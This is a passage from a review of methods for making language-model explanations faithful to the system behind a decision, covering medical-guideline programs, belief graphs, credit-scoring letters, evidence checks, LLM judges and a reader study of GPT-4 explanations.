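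The program's output depends heavily on the facts it receives. Its agreement with the reference was 67.0% when the language model extracted those facts, but 24.7% when the program received a free-text profile and a stage predicted by the language model. An explanation listing the program's steps would be equally faithful to the program in both settings.

A letter could also recommend the right treatment but state wrong facts, such as a tumour stage that the patient doesn't have. MedDEx got the full tumour stage exactly right in at most 31.9% of cases. Removing the stage calculator lowered staging accuracy by 18.8 percentage points but agreement on the treatment plan by only 1.3, so a wrong stage often leads to the same treatment.

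Some guidelines also allow several treatments for the same patient. The program then returns all of them, and the language model chooses one. The program's steps explain why those treatments were available, but not why the model chose a particular one.

Someone also has to write the rules. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help with the code, then tested and reviewed it themselves. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model extracts rules from British clinical guidelines and a logic solver applies them to facts from a patient's description. If the language model misses an exception in the guideline, the explanation will be faithful to the program but wrong about the guideline.

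By contrast, *MedGuideX* (2026) trains the language model itself to follow guideline decision trees. A reviewer can compare the model's written reasoning with the correct path through the tree. But no separate program ensures that the model followed this path to reach its answer, so the explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful.

### Graphs of beliefs and arguments

A guideline isn't available for every question. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, have the language model supply the structure itself. Their system, REFLEX, answers multiple-choice questions in three steps:

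1. **Build a graph.** The language model generates statements that would support each possible answer, then statements that would support those. It also judges whether each statement is true and whether each inference is valid, with a level of confidence. Kassner and colleagues call a statement a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.
2. **Find contradictions.** The graph links each statement to its negation and includes a rule that there should be only one answer.
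3. **Repair the graph.** A constraint solver looks for the cheapest way to make the beliefs consistent. Reversing a belief or breaking a rule costs as much as the confidence attached to it.

In one of their examples, the question is whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The language model answers "yes" for both and is more confident about spiders. It also accepts that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. With invented confidences, the main options might cost:

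| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep both answers and break the one-answer rule | 1.0 |
| Reject spiders | 0.9 |
| Reject giraffes and break the inference from mammals | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |

The solver rejects spiders, although the language model alone would have chosen them. An explanation based on the facts about mammals is faithful to this decision, because those facts made the penalty for rejecting giraffes too high.

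Kassner and colleagues claim faithfulness for the overall system, not for the language model's internal reasoning. The graph doesn't show why the model answered that spiders give live birth, or whether it used the fact about mammals when it first answered about giraffes.

REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to 96–97% on three sets of science and reasoning questions, while accuracy hardly changed. Consistency here means how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the premises. Consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Among 50 incorrect answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver didn't correct. For instance, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because the graph didn't state that people have two.

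The full graphs average over 350 nodes per question, so a letter could include only a small part of one. Whoever writes the letter has to select that part and could leave out the belief that determined the answer.

Dejl and colleagues use a graph of arguments in their system, ArgEval, which recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines and lists arguments for and against each treatment, together with the patients each argument applies to and a strength from 0 to 1. For a particular patient, a program removes the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest. If the supporting arguments are stronger than the opposing ones, the score is

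score = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (support − opposition)

where v₀ is the starting score. With a starting score of 0.5, support of 0.8 and opposition of 0.4, a treatment scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Without the opposing argument, it would score 0.9. As with *ARGORA*, this shows exactly how much each argument matters, but not why the language model gave it that strength.

Dejl and colleagues compared 16 versions of ArgEval on 360 simulated patients and nine treatments. The recommendations matched the reference labels 44% of the time in the worst version and 88% in the best, although the explanations were faithful by construction in both.

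ArgEval's advantage is that people can correct it. *MArgE* (2025) summarises earlier systems of this type, which build a new graph for every claim they check. ArgEval reuses one graph per treatment, so a doctor's correction to an argument for one patient also applies to later patients with the same condition.

### Training the explanation generator on a graph

Other researchers leave the decision to a neural network and use a graph to guide the explanation. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this with G-Tex, described in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They first train a model only to answer questions, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. They use its internal weights to work out which words mattered most, and connect these words in a graph. They then add a layer that processes this graph and train the extended model to give both an answer and an explanation.

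The important words come from the model before this last round of training. The extended model may rely on different words when it answers, so the graph doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran the word-insertion test that Parcalabescu and Frank criticise, using random adjectives and 16 altered versions of each question. They counted a case as unfaithful if at least one explanation left out an adjective that had changed the answer.

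The table shows results for two older language models, T5 and BART. The comparison methods are ordinary training and training with the important words listed in the prompt. Each cell gives the share of unfaithful cases, first among all cases and then among those where an adjective changed the answer.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Words in the prompt | G-Tex |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, relation between two sentences | 17.7% / 47.7% | 14.7% / 43.6% | 11.1% / 33.8% |
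| BART, relation between two sentences | 22.5% / 57.7% | 24.5% / 57.5% | 14.8% / 44.7% |
| T5, common sense | 69.0% / 92.4% | 68.9% / 93.3% | 57.5% / 90.5% |
| BART, common sense | 70.5% / 91.1% | 68.8% / 90.2% | 58.3% / 87.9% |

The largest improvement that Yuan and colleagues highlight is the drop of 12.18 percentage points for BART on common sense. Most of it comes from adjectives changing BART's answer less often, rather than from better explanations. The two figures in each cell imply that adjectives changed the answer in about 77% of cases with ordinary training and 66% with G-Tex. If explanations had omitted the adjective as often as they did with ordinary training, the total would still have fallen by about ten points. The improvement on the sentence task is more convincing, because the second figure also fell by 13 to 14 points.

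Results also varied with the type of graph. When the graph linked pairs of important words, the overall rate for T5 on common sense rose to 76.9%, worse than with ordinary training. On a third dataset, every method with BART failed the test in every case.

A model could pass this test by mentioning every word in the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train for faithfulness directly. The model gets a reward when its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't. After training a model on this test, developers need a different one to check whether its explanations have become more faithful in general.

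### Connecting a language model to another model's internals

All these methods change or replace the deciding system, but GSPELL, the method presented in *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), leaves it unchanged. GSPELL explains the predictions of a graph neural network, which classifies an item partly from the items linked to it. For example, the network might classify a product using what customers bought with it.

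They argue that a language model should not, in principle, explain a network's prediction from the input and output alone. Another network could make the same predictions for different reasons, and the language model could not tell them apart. GSPELL therefore gives the language model some access to the network's internals. The network represents each item as a list of numbers, and a second, small network, the projector, translates this list into a few artificial words that the language model can process. The language model then labels each linked item as supporting the prediction or not and describes it in a sentence.

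The researchers tested these labels by rerunning the network with only the supporting items. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the network made the same prediction as before. Each cell gives the fidelity, then the average number of items in the explanation.

| Explanation method | Amazon products | Scientific papers (Cora) | Wikipedia articles (WikiCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (no language model) | 94.5% / 5.7 | 96.5% / 17.9 | 99.0% / 1,931 |
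| Random half of the linked items | 91.0% / 7.3 | 93.7% / 18.7 | 93.3% / 995 |
| Language model alone | 86.0% / 4.9 | 94.5% / 3.3 | 91.4% / 21.2 |
| GSPELL | 91.1% / 4.3 | 86.5% / 2.1 | 86.5% / 12.8 |
| Only the item itself | 67.8% / 1 | 77.5% / 1 | 72.3% / 1 |

GSPELL's explanations are short, and they preserve more predictions than the item alone does. But random selection preserves as many or more by including more items, so the fidelity of explanations is hard to interpret without considering their size. On two of the three datasets, the language model alone had higher fidelity than GSPELL, with somewhat longer explanations. The evidence that the projector makes explanations more faithful is therefore mixed.

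In another test, removing the supporting items lowered the network's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on Amazon, 5.8 on Cora and 4.2 on WikiCS, more than removing the same number of random items did. However, removing the items that the language model had labelled as *not* supporting the prediction also lowered accuracy, by 3.0, 7.8 and 4.7 points respectively. On Cora and WikiCS, this drop was larger than the one from removing the supporting items, perhaps because there were more non-supporting items.

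Neither test covers the sentences. In one example, the network had classified a product as sports equipment, and the language model described a linked product as "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band", a guess based on the artificial words. Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that GSPELL doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness, partly because the projector's training doesn't directly reward good explanations.

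### What each approach costs

The approaches differ in what they require from an organisation that already has a working system.

| Approach | Effect on accuracy | Data and labour | Deciding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK-iL | Up to 14% and 23% better than ordinary fine-tuning on its two datasets | A guideline, and expert labels that record the conditions | Replaced |
| MedDEx | 0.3 to 17 points above the best alternative on two benchmarks | Code and tests for every guideline | Replaced |
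| REFLEX | Between 0.2 points lower and 1 point higher | No examples from the new task, but many queries per question | Kept, but a solver can overrule it |
| ArgEval | Between 43 points lower and 2 points higher than asking the language model directly | Guidelines, and expert review of the arguments | Replaced |
| G-Tex | Between 15 points lower and 6 points higher than ordinary training | Human-written explanations for training | Retrained with an extra layer |
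| GSPELL | None | Training the projector, and 31 to 77 seconds per explanation | Unchanged, but its internals must be accessible |

A lender that wants to keep its random forest can't use most of these methods. GSPELL doesn't change the deciding model, but it needs a neural network's internal representations, which a random forest doesn't have. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor may have no access to the model's internals.

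The case for built-in structure is stronger when an organisation is designing a new system to read documents. If the system uses rules to make the decision, a lender can store each fact the language model extracted, along with its source passage. The lender can then tell the applicant by letter that the system read her monthly income as $2,000. If her payslip shows $3,000, she can point out the mistake, and the lender can correct the figure and rerun the same rules.

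## Checking the text against the evidence it was given

Storing the facts behind a decision helps an applicant only if the letter reports those facts correctly. A language model's output can contradict the evidence in its prompt, even when that evidence is accurate and clearly labelled.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, document a case of this in a credit-scoring system they built. The part that makes the decision combines five models trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. To explain a decision, a program computes SHAP and LIME attributions for the application, rescales and averages them, and puts the four largest in a prompt, each with its direction and size. The prompt also contains the applicant's details and the predicted risk. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, then writes the explanation.

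In their example, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% probability of default. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of "their age, income, and home ownership status" and that the purpose of the loan raised it further. Most of this explanation contradicts the attributions, even though it sounds reasonable.

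### Three checks

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks to run on every text:

- **Membership:** every factor the text names is among the drivers listed in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text has each named factor raising or lowering the risk, as the sign of its attribution indicates.
- **Coverage:** the text names the largest driver.

Here are the results for phi-2's text:

| Factor | Evidence | Text | Membership | Direction | Coverage |
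|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.3297) | Not mentioned | – | – | Fail |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk | Pass | Pass | – |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk (−0.0720) | Raises risk | Pass | Fail | – |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.0569) | Raises risk | Pass | Fail | – |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.0092) | Raises risk | Fail | Fail | – |

The text gets the direction wrong for three of the four factors it names, so its sign agreement is 0.25. It also leaves out the loan amount, which had about three times the impact of the next-largest factor. An applicant who relied on this text might look for a loan with a different purpose when the obvious step is to borrow less.

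Age wasn't one of the four drivers, but it was among the applicant's details in phi-2's prompt. Leaving unnecessary details out would make this kind of error less likely.

Some of the text falls outside all three checks. For example, phi-2 wrote that the case resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership. The prompt included an instruction to compare the case with typical patterns but no data on other borrowers, so any answer would have been a guess. Developers should request a comparison only if they include the figures for it in the prompt.

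This example shows that a model can write an incorrect text even when its prompt contains the correct directions. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one text from a small, old model isn't enough to tell how often such errors happen.

### Why the text went wrong

Pratama and Tseng looked for causes in the evidence and measured three weaknesses:

- **Unstable signs.** They computed attributions for 100 applicants. Income had its more common sign for only 53% of them, compared with 63% for renting and 79% for the venture purpose.
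- **Disagreement between methods.** SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently (a rank correlation of 0.43, which was not statistically significant). LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP. Averaging two such rankings can produce a list that matches neither.
- **Missing evidence.** The four largest drivers made up 72.3% of an applicant's attributions by size, on average. The prompt therefore left out more than a quarter.

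These are good reasons to be careful with the evidence, but they don't explain why phi-2 contradicted the signs in its prompt. A sign that varies between applicants isn't necessarily unreliable. For example, income might lower the risk of a small loan and raise the risk of a large one. A better test of reliability would be to recompute the attribution for the same applicant, using a different sample of other borrowers as background, and see whether the sign changes.

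Pratama and Tseng also suggest that phi-2's prior beliefs about credit overrode the evidence. This could explain what phi-2 wrote about the venture purpose, since many people consider such loans risky. It explains the statement about income less well, because a high income normally suggests a lower risk, and the attribution indicated the same. Perhaps phi-2 presented every factor it named as a reason for the high risk stated in the prompt. Larger studies have found both kinds of error.

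### A true sentence that fails the checks

The flag for past defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in the combined model, although it was among the strongest in a simpler linear model. Pratama and Tseng attribute the low rank to the loan grade, which already reflects past defaults, as in the earlier invented example. A letter based on the attributions would therefore leave out past defaults. It could pass all three checks and describe the model accurately but still mislead the applicant about the decision.

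The membership check can make this worse. A letter that correctly explains that a past default lowered the applicant's grade fails the check, because the default isn't among the four drivers. A lender that wants to explain the whole procedure has to add the grading rule and the applicant's default to the evidence before running the checks.

### How often language models get the evidence wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide error rates for a much larger set of letters. They used four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law students. From each, they took 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction from a random forest. Five language models then wrote letters explaining the resulting decision to each person, such as a refused loan or a denied promotion. Only the loan refusals match their dataset's purpose, and the other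 decisions are hypothetical.

Each prompt contained the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model, Grok 4.20, extracted each letter's statements about these features for comparison with the evidence. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table shows averages across the four datasets.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranks |
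|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

With three features per letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get a direction wrong in up to about 4% of letters. GPT-4o mini would make nearly one direction error per letter on average. Rank errors are less serious than their number suggests, because most only reorder the correct three features, and swapping two features counts as two errors.

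Newer models would probably do better. But the small models made most of the errors, and some organisations prefer a small model they can run themselves so that applicants' data stay in-house.

### Prior beliefs and invented reasons

In 86% of the direction errors, the letter presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods" and describe two ways they arise.

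Sometimes the language model follows its general expectations instead of the evidence. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 letters, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. It also never correctly described three German loan features that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account.

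*How good is my story?* found signs of this in 2024. The researchers reversed the sign of every SHAP value in the prompt and had four language models write narratives from the altered table. The models restored between 15% and 31% of the original directions, compared with the roughly 4% expected from their usual error rate. In the student data, they most often restored the direction for the number of classes a student had failed.

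Restoring the direction made those texts more sensible, but it would be harmful in practice. If a school's model really treated failed classes as a good sign, the school would need to know, and a language model that silently corrected the direction would hide the fault.

In other cases, the evidence contains no obvious reason for the decision, so the language model makes one up. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three top features pointed towards passing. They were still assigned to remedial classes because the threshold was a predicted 10% risk of failing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of these good features as risks. For example, students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". An accurate letter would have explained that their record was good but the threshold was low.

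GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts it was given. It told employees who had outside job offers that they had received few, then explained why this counted against them. Pratama and Tseng's three checks don't compare the values in the text with those in the evidence, so lenders should add a fourth check that does.

These findings don't mean that language models ignore the evidence. A test in *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, replaced the trained prediction model with an untrained one and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Across 30 cases, the two sets of explanations had little in common, so the text did depend on the evidence. The test doesn't show that the explanations are strictly faithful to the evidence, as the paper claims, because GPT-4o mini's letters would also change with the evidence and still reverse some directions.

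### Who gets the wrong explanation

An error that depends only on a feature's value can still affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini therefore gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. Relabelling young employees as older hardly changed their results, so the errors came from their work histories rather than from how the language model treated their age.

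Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant group differences in accuracy, none of them in letters by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. But these two models' letters did differ between groups in other ways. When the prompt included race, Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%.

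The assurance was true, but it took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters with the assurance mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% in letters without it. None of the checks above would detect these omissions, because every statement in the letter is correct.

Hiding race, sex, age and health from the language model removed most of the differences between groups in what the letters mentioned and in their tone. It didn't remove the differences in accuracy, and it made GPT-4o mini invent more values. That model's value accuracy for women in the Saudi data was 95.6% with these attributes in the prompt and 84.2% without them. With the attributes hidden, only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences, though samples of 100 people could miss small ones. An organisation should therefore measure errors separately for each group,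 not just on average.

### Using a second language model as a judge

Developers can also ask a language model to judge the whole text, instead of extracting each claim and using a program to compare it with the evidence. In *Explingo*, an early system of this kind, GPT-4o wrote the narratives and, with a different prompt, graded them for accuracy, completeness and style. If a narrative scored badly, the application could show the original SHAP graph instead.

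The grader's accuracy scores agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 narratives. This is probably optimistic, because the researchers had adjusted the grading prompt using the same 50. On new narratives, the grader made at least one clear mistake. A narrative correctly reported that a model had predicted a mushroom was more likely to be poisonous partly because it had no odour, but the grader marked this as inaccurate. The researchers speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. Evidently, a model that grades narratives can make the same kind of error as one that writes them, and reject correct text because the evidence seems wrong.

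*Explingo* also found that adding three handwritten examples to the prompt raised the average style score from 2.5 to 3.7 out of 4 but lowered the accuracy score from 4.0 to 3.1. Part of that drop could be due to the grader's mistakes.

How much a judge helps depends heavily on which model does the judging. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) had three open language models explain the output of five XAI methods. The researchers labelled the explanations by hand and found errors in 22% to 41% of them, depending on the language model.

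The most accurate writer, gpt-oss-20b, made errors in 209 of 940 explanations. According to the counts in the paper, two other models did very differently as judges of this set:

| Judge | Wrong explanations rejected | Correct explanations rejected | Errors among accepted explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 22% |

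With DeepSeek-R1-14B as the judge, users would have received about as many errors per explanation as with no judge. A lender should therefore test its judge on texts with known errors, which it can easily create by reversing a direction, swapping two features or deleting a feature in correct letters.

### Revising the text after each check

A failed check can also help to fix the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a loop with four steps:

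1. **Generate.** A language model writes a narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP values.
2. **Extract.** A language model lists the rank, direction and value that the narrative states for each feature.
3. **Compare.** Ordinary code compares this list with the SHAP table and reports any errors.
4. **Revise.** The first model rewrites the narrative using this feedback, and the loop returns to step 2. It stops when the check finds no errors or after a fixed number of rounds.

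The report from step 3 names the feature and the type of error but not the correction. He and Martens therefore also tested a critic that adds instructions for fixing the error, such as changing an influence from positive to negative. One version of the critic uses fixed rules, and the other has a language model summarise the instructions. In two further designs, a coherence agent also suggests ways to improve the text's flow.

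All designs started from the same 100 narratives, which an older DeepSeek model had written. The table shows how many narratives still contained errors when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the language-model work.

| Feedback | Before revision | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic (language model) | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Critic (fixed rules) | 30 | 10 | 8 |
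| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Fixed-rule critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The simplest feedback worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because the prompt still contained the SHAP table and the model could look up the correct value. Three other models did better with the fixed-rule critic than with the list of errors alone. The number of narratives that still had errors fell from 21 to 5 for Mistral Medium 3.1, from 14 to 7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 23 to 12 for Llama 3.3, but rose from 6 to 10 for GPT-5.

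Adding the coherence agent undid most of the improvement. It might suggest moving similar features next to each other, which changed their order of importance, or reversing the direction of a feature's influence to fit common sense. The order was affected most. With the language-model critic, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, while direction accuracy still rose from 95.8% to 98.0%. Any editing for style should therefore come before the last check.

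Explicit instructions can also cause trouble. In one narrative about a student, the features were in the right order, but the text introduced the least important one with the words "most critically". The critic's rules covered only sentence order, so its instruction was to move sentences that were already in place. Claude left the text unchanged, and the error remained.

The counts in the table also include some false alarms. The model that extracts the claims can misread a text, especially when it has to work out a ranking from words such as "slightly" and "minor". When He and Martens examined the remaining errors by hand, they found that, for Claude, the critics had done about as well as the plain list. Combining the extractions of five models by majority vote reduced the number of narratives with reported errors from 3 to 1 in Claude's best design but made some of DeepSeek's results worse.

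They didn't look for errors that the extraction had missed. In *How good is my story?*, a similar extraction step flagged all 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from scrambled SHAP tables, so such misses may be rare. But a loop that rewrites a text until it passes could still favour wording that the checker misreads. Using a different model for the final check would reduce this risk.

He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, but most models stopped improving after the second. Misreadings by the checker caused most of the remaining errors.

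### Checking causal arrows and triples

The same checks can cover other kinds of structured knowledge if the extraction step returns links instead of signed features. The step would list each claimed cause and its effect for a causal graph, and the subject, relation and object of each claim for a knowledge graph.

Suppose that, in the case of the applicant who waited eleven days, missing papers hold up the file, income verification needs a complete file, and the decision needs both income verification and the credit record. Assume also that the credit record doesn't wait for income verification. For the applicant with a past default, the knowledge graph states that past defaults lower the loan grade and that car loans have a maximum term of 36 months. The checks would treat sentences from their letters like this:

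| Sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| "Your missing papers delayed your income verification" | Passes, because the arrows form a path from one to the other |
| "Your income verification delayed the completion of your file" | Fails on direction, because it reverses an arrow |
| "Your income verification delayed your credit record" | Fails on membership, because there is no such arrow |
| "Your past default lowered your loan grade" | Passes, because it matches a triple |
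| "We refused the loan because of the 36-month limit" | Fails on membership, because no triple links the limit to the decision |

The third sentence shows why the program has to use the right graph. The credit record did arrive after income verification, so the claim might pass a check against a process model.

To check some claims, the program needs a computed result as well as a list of links. For example, "Your missing papers delayed the decision by a week" follows a real path from the papers to the decision, but the earlier calculation showed that it is false.

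Coverage also needs a new definition, since causal arrows and knowledge-graph triples usually have no sizes to rank. The developer could require the letter to name whatever determined the outcome, such as the last document to arrive. For the refused loan, the letter would have to name the loan grade and the past default that lowered it.

### Errors in the evidence itself

If the attributions are wrong, a letter that repeats them accurately will pass every check. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, separated errors in the attributions from errors in the writing. They trained a small language model to reproduce another model's estimates and explain them. In a simulation with known true answers, the small model reproduced correct estimates almost perfectly and cited no irrelevant factors. When the estimates came from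 a realistic machine-learning model, almost all the remaining error came from that model, but the text of the explanations was no worse.

Pan and colleagues then applied the method to real data on students taking advanced mathematics courses, and 98.8% of the explanations passed their checks. This figure measures how well the text matches the estimates, not whether the estimates are right.

One of their checks would also be useful to lenders. It requires the text to state any part of the estimate that the listed factors don't explain. In their example, a student's predicted chance of going to college is 0.31, made up of an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong mathematics results, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus an unexplained 0.01. Phi-2's prompt omitted a much larger share of the evidence without any such statement.

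The sign of an attribution can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values with the effect of directly changing the features. The sizes were moderately correlated (about 0.26), but the directions were not (−0.05). The features were internal parts of a language model, so these numbers don't apply to credit scoring. A lender can check its own attributions by changing the input and rerunning the scoring model.

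The checks also cannot determine whether a correct reason helps the applicant. For the family seeking public housing, for example, excess assets were only one of two barriers.

### When to use a fixed template

Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template when a text fails their checks. For their example, the template might produce: "The loan amount raised your risk score most. Your income and the purpose of the loan lowered it." Code chooses "raised" or "lowered" from the sign of each attribution, so the text can't reverse the direction of an effect. The template's text would be less pleasant to read than phi-2's but would describe the attributions correctly.

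Given how little He and Martens gained from further rounds, two revisions seem a sensible limit before the system switches to the template. The lender could also use the template from the start when language models are most likely to invent a reason, for example when all the main features favoured the applicant. But if a rerun of the scoring model contradicts the attributions, the template would repeat the error, so a person should review the case before any letter goes out.

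The lender should also record who receives the template. With a model like GPT-4o mini, letters to women in the Saudi data would fail the checks more often than letters to men, so women would receive the template's shorter explanation more often.

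## Testing explanations on readers

A letter can match its evidence exactly and still leave the applicant with the wrong idea of why the bank refused her. Checking for this means testing the letter on readers. Most studies ask readers for their opinions, such as how complete or trustworthy an explanation seems. A few test what readers can do afterwards, such as answer questions or notice when the system is wrong. Some scores sound like readers' opinions but come from elsewhere, such as NEURON's "human-aligned" scores, which a second language model produced.

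### Late pizzas, parking fines and loan offers

The SAX4BPM user study is the most direct test of how readers respond to explanations from a language model that is given process or causal knowledge. Fahland and colleagues collected 49 completed questionnaires from computer science students in Eindhoven, IBM Research employees and members of an online survey community. They analysed 47 after checking for outliers.

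The questionnaire covered three business processes. For each one, respondents read a description of the process, a question about it (such as why pizzas arrive late), a reference explanation by the researchers, and an explanation by GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to two groups, which read different GPT-4 explanations. In each process, GPT-4 had received an extra kind of knowledge for one of the groups:

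| Process | Knowledge for both groups | Extra knowledge for one group |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery (simulated) | Importance values | Process view |
| Parking fines (simulated) | Process view and importance values | Causal view |
| Loan approval (public dataset) | Process view | Causal view |

Every prompt contained at least one kind of knowledge, so the study doesn't compare grounded explanations with ungrounded ones.

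Respondents rated each GPT-4 explanation against the reference on 24 statements, using a scale from 1 to 7. Nine statements measure perceived fidelity, which combines completeness, soundness and "causability" (how well the explanation conveys causes). Another nine measure interpretability, which combines clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. The remaining six measure the respondent's trust in the language model and curiosity about the question.

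Perceived fidelity is a reader's judgement of the text and doesn't measure the deciding system. Respondents were better informed than usual because they could compare GPT-4's reasons with those in a reference explanation that the researchers considered correct. An applicant who receives a real letter can't make this comparison. The researchers had also checked GPT-4's texts against the reference before the study, much as Bayer and colleagues verified their answers about the screw-placing robot, so the ratings can't show whether the extra knowledge prevents errors.

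Each arrow in the table below goes from the average rating without the extra knowledge to the average with it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the knowledge had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Process | Perceived fidelity | p | Interpretability | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | 3.86 → 4.44 | 0.12 | 4.16 → 3.98 | 0.51 |
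| Parking fines | 3.23 → 3.71 | 0.107 | 3.63 → 2.56 | < 0.001 |
| Loan approval | 3.62 → 4.05 | 0.16 | 3.25 → 3.31 | 0.81 |

Fahland and colleagues conclude that added knowledge raised perceived fidelity but lowered interpretability. The simple comparisons only partly support this. None of the differences in fidelity is significant, and interpretability fell clearly only for parking fines, while for loans it rose slightly.

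This isn't good evidence that the knowledge had no effect, either. All three differences in fidelity are about half a point in the same direction, and a joint analysis of the three processes might have found a significant effect. One group rating more generously couldn't explain the pattern, because one group received the extra knowledge for pizzas and loans and the other received it for parking fines. Given how much the ratings varied, the study would have needed about 75 people per group, instead of 24 and 23, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in a single process.

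Each group also read only one GPT-4 explanation per process, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The same prompt can produce a better or worse text, so a difference between two texts isn't necessarily due to the knowledge behind them. The researchers left the length to GPT-4, and a longer text can easily seem more complete but less compact. That would raise fidelity and lower interpretability even if the extra sentences added nothing to the answer.

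### Adjusting for trust and curiosity

Fahland and colleagues then repeated the comparisons with an analysis of covariance, which compares groups while adjusting for other variables, here trust and curiosity. For perceived fidelity, they report F(3,44) = 7.60 for pizzas, 3.67 for parking fines and 19.16 for loans. All three results are significant, and the researchers conclude that the type of knowledge affected the ratings.

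However, these figures appear to come from a test of the whole statistical model. The 3 in F(3,44) matches three terms tested together (group, trust and curiosity), and would be a 1 if the test covered the group alone. For loans, the group alone explained 4.2% of the variation in fidelity ratings, while the full model explained 57.2%. Most of that increase probably comes from trust, which was highly significant by itself (F = 51.40). So the result mainly shows that people who trust the language model rate its explanations more highly.

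The adjusted averages allow a rough test of the effect of the knowledge itself. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. With this many respondents, the ratio must be at least about 2.02 for the difference to be significant.

| Process | Adjusted difference in fidelity | Standard error | Ratio |
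|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Parking fines | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Loan approval | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

The pizza result is right at the threshold and the other two are below it, so adjusting for trust and curiosity doesn't make all three uncertain differences clear.

Trust is also a questionable variable to adjust for, because respondents rated it after reading the explanation. If the causal view improved the explanation, it could have raised both trust and perceived fidelity, and adjusting for trust would then remove part of the effect under study. The two ratings also overlap in meaning. When judges sorted the statements by topic while the questionnaire was being designed, a third of the judges put one of the soundness statements under trust.

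Fahland and colleagues also write that the improvement in fidelity may disappear when readers have little trust in the language model. To test this, they would need to compare how the knowledge affects readers who trust the language model and readers who don't. A statistical model with only three terms, for group, trust and curiosity, can't make that comparison.

### Two inconsistencies in the preprint

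The preprint's table of conditions assigns the parking-fines explanation based on the causal view to group 2, but its description of the experiment assigns it to group 1. If the description were right, the causal view would have lowered perceived fidelity from 3.71 to 3.23 and raised interpretability from 2.56 to 3.63. The figures above follow the table, which is probably correct because it fits the researchers' conclusion.

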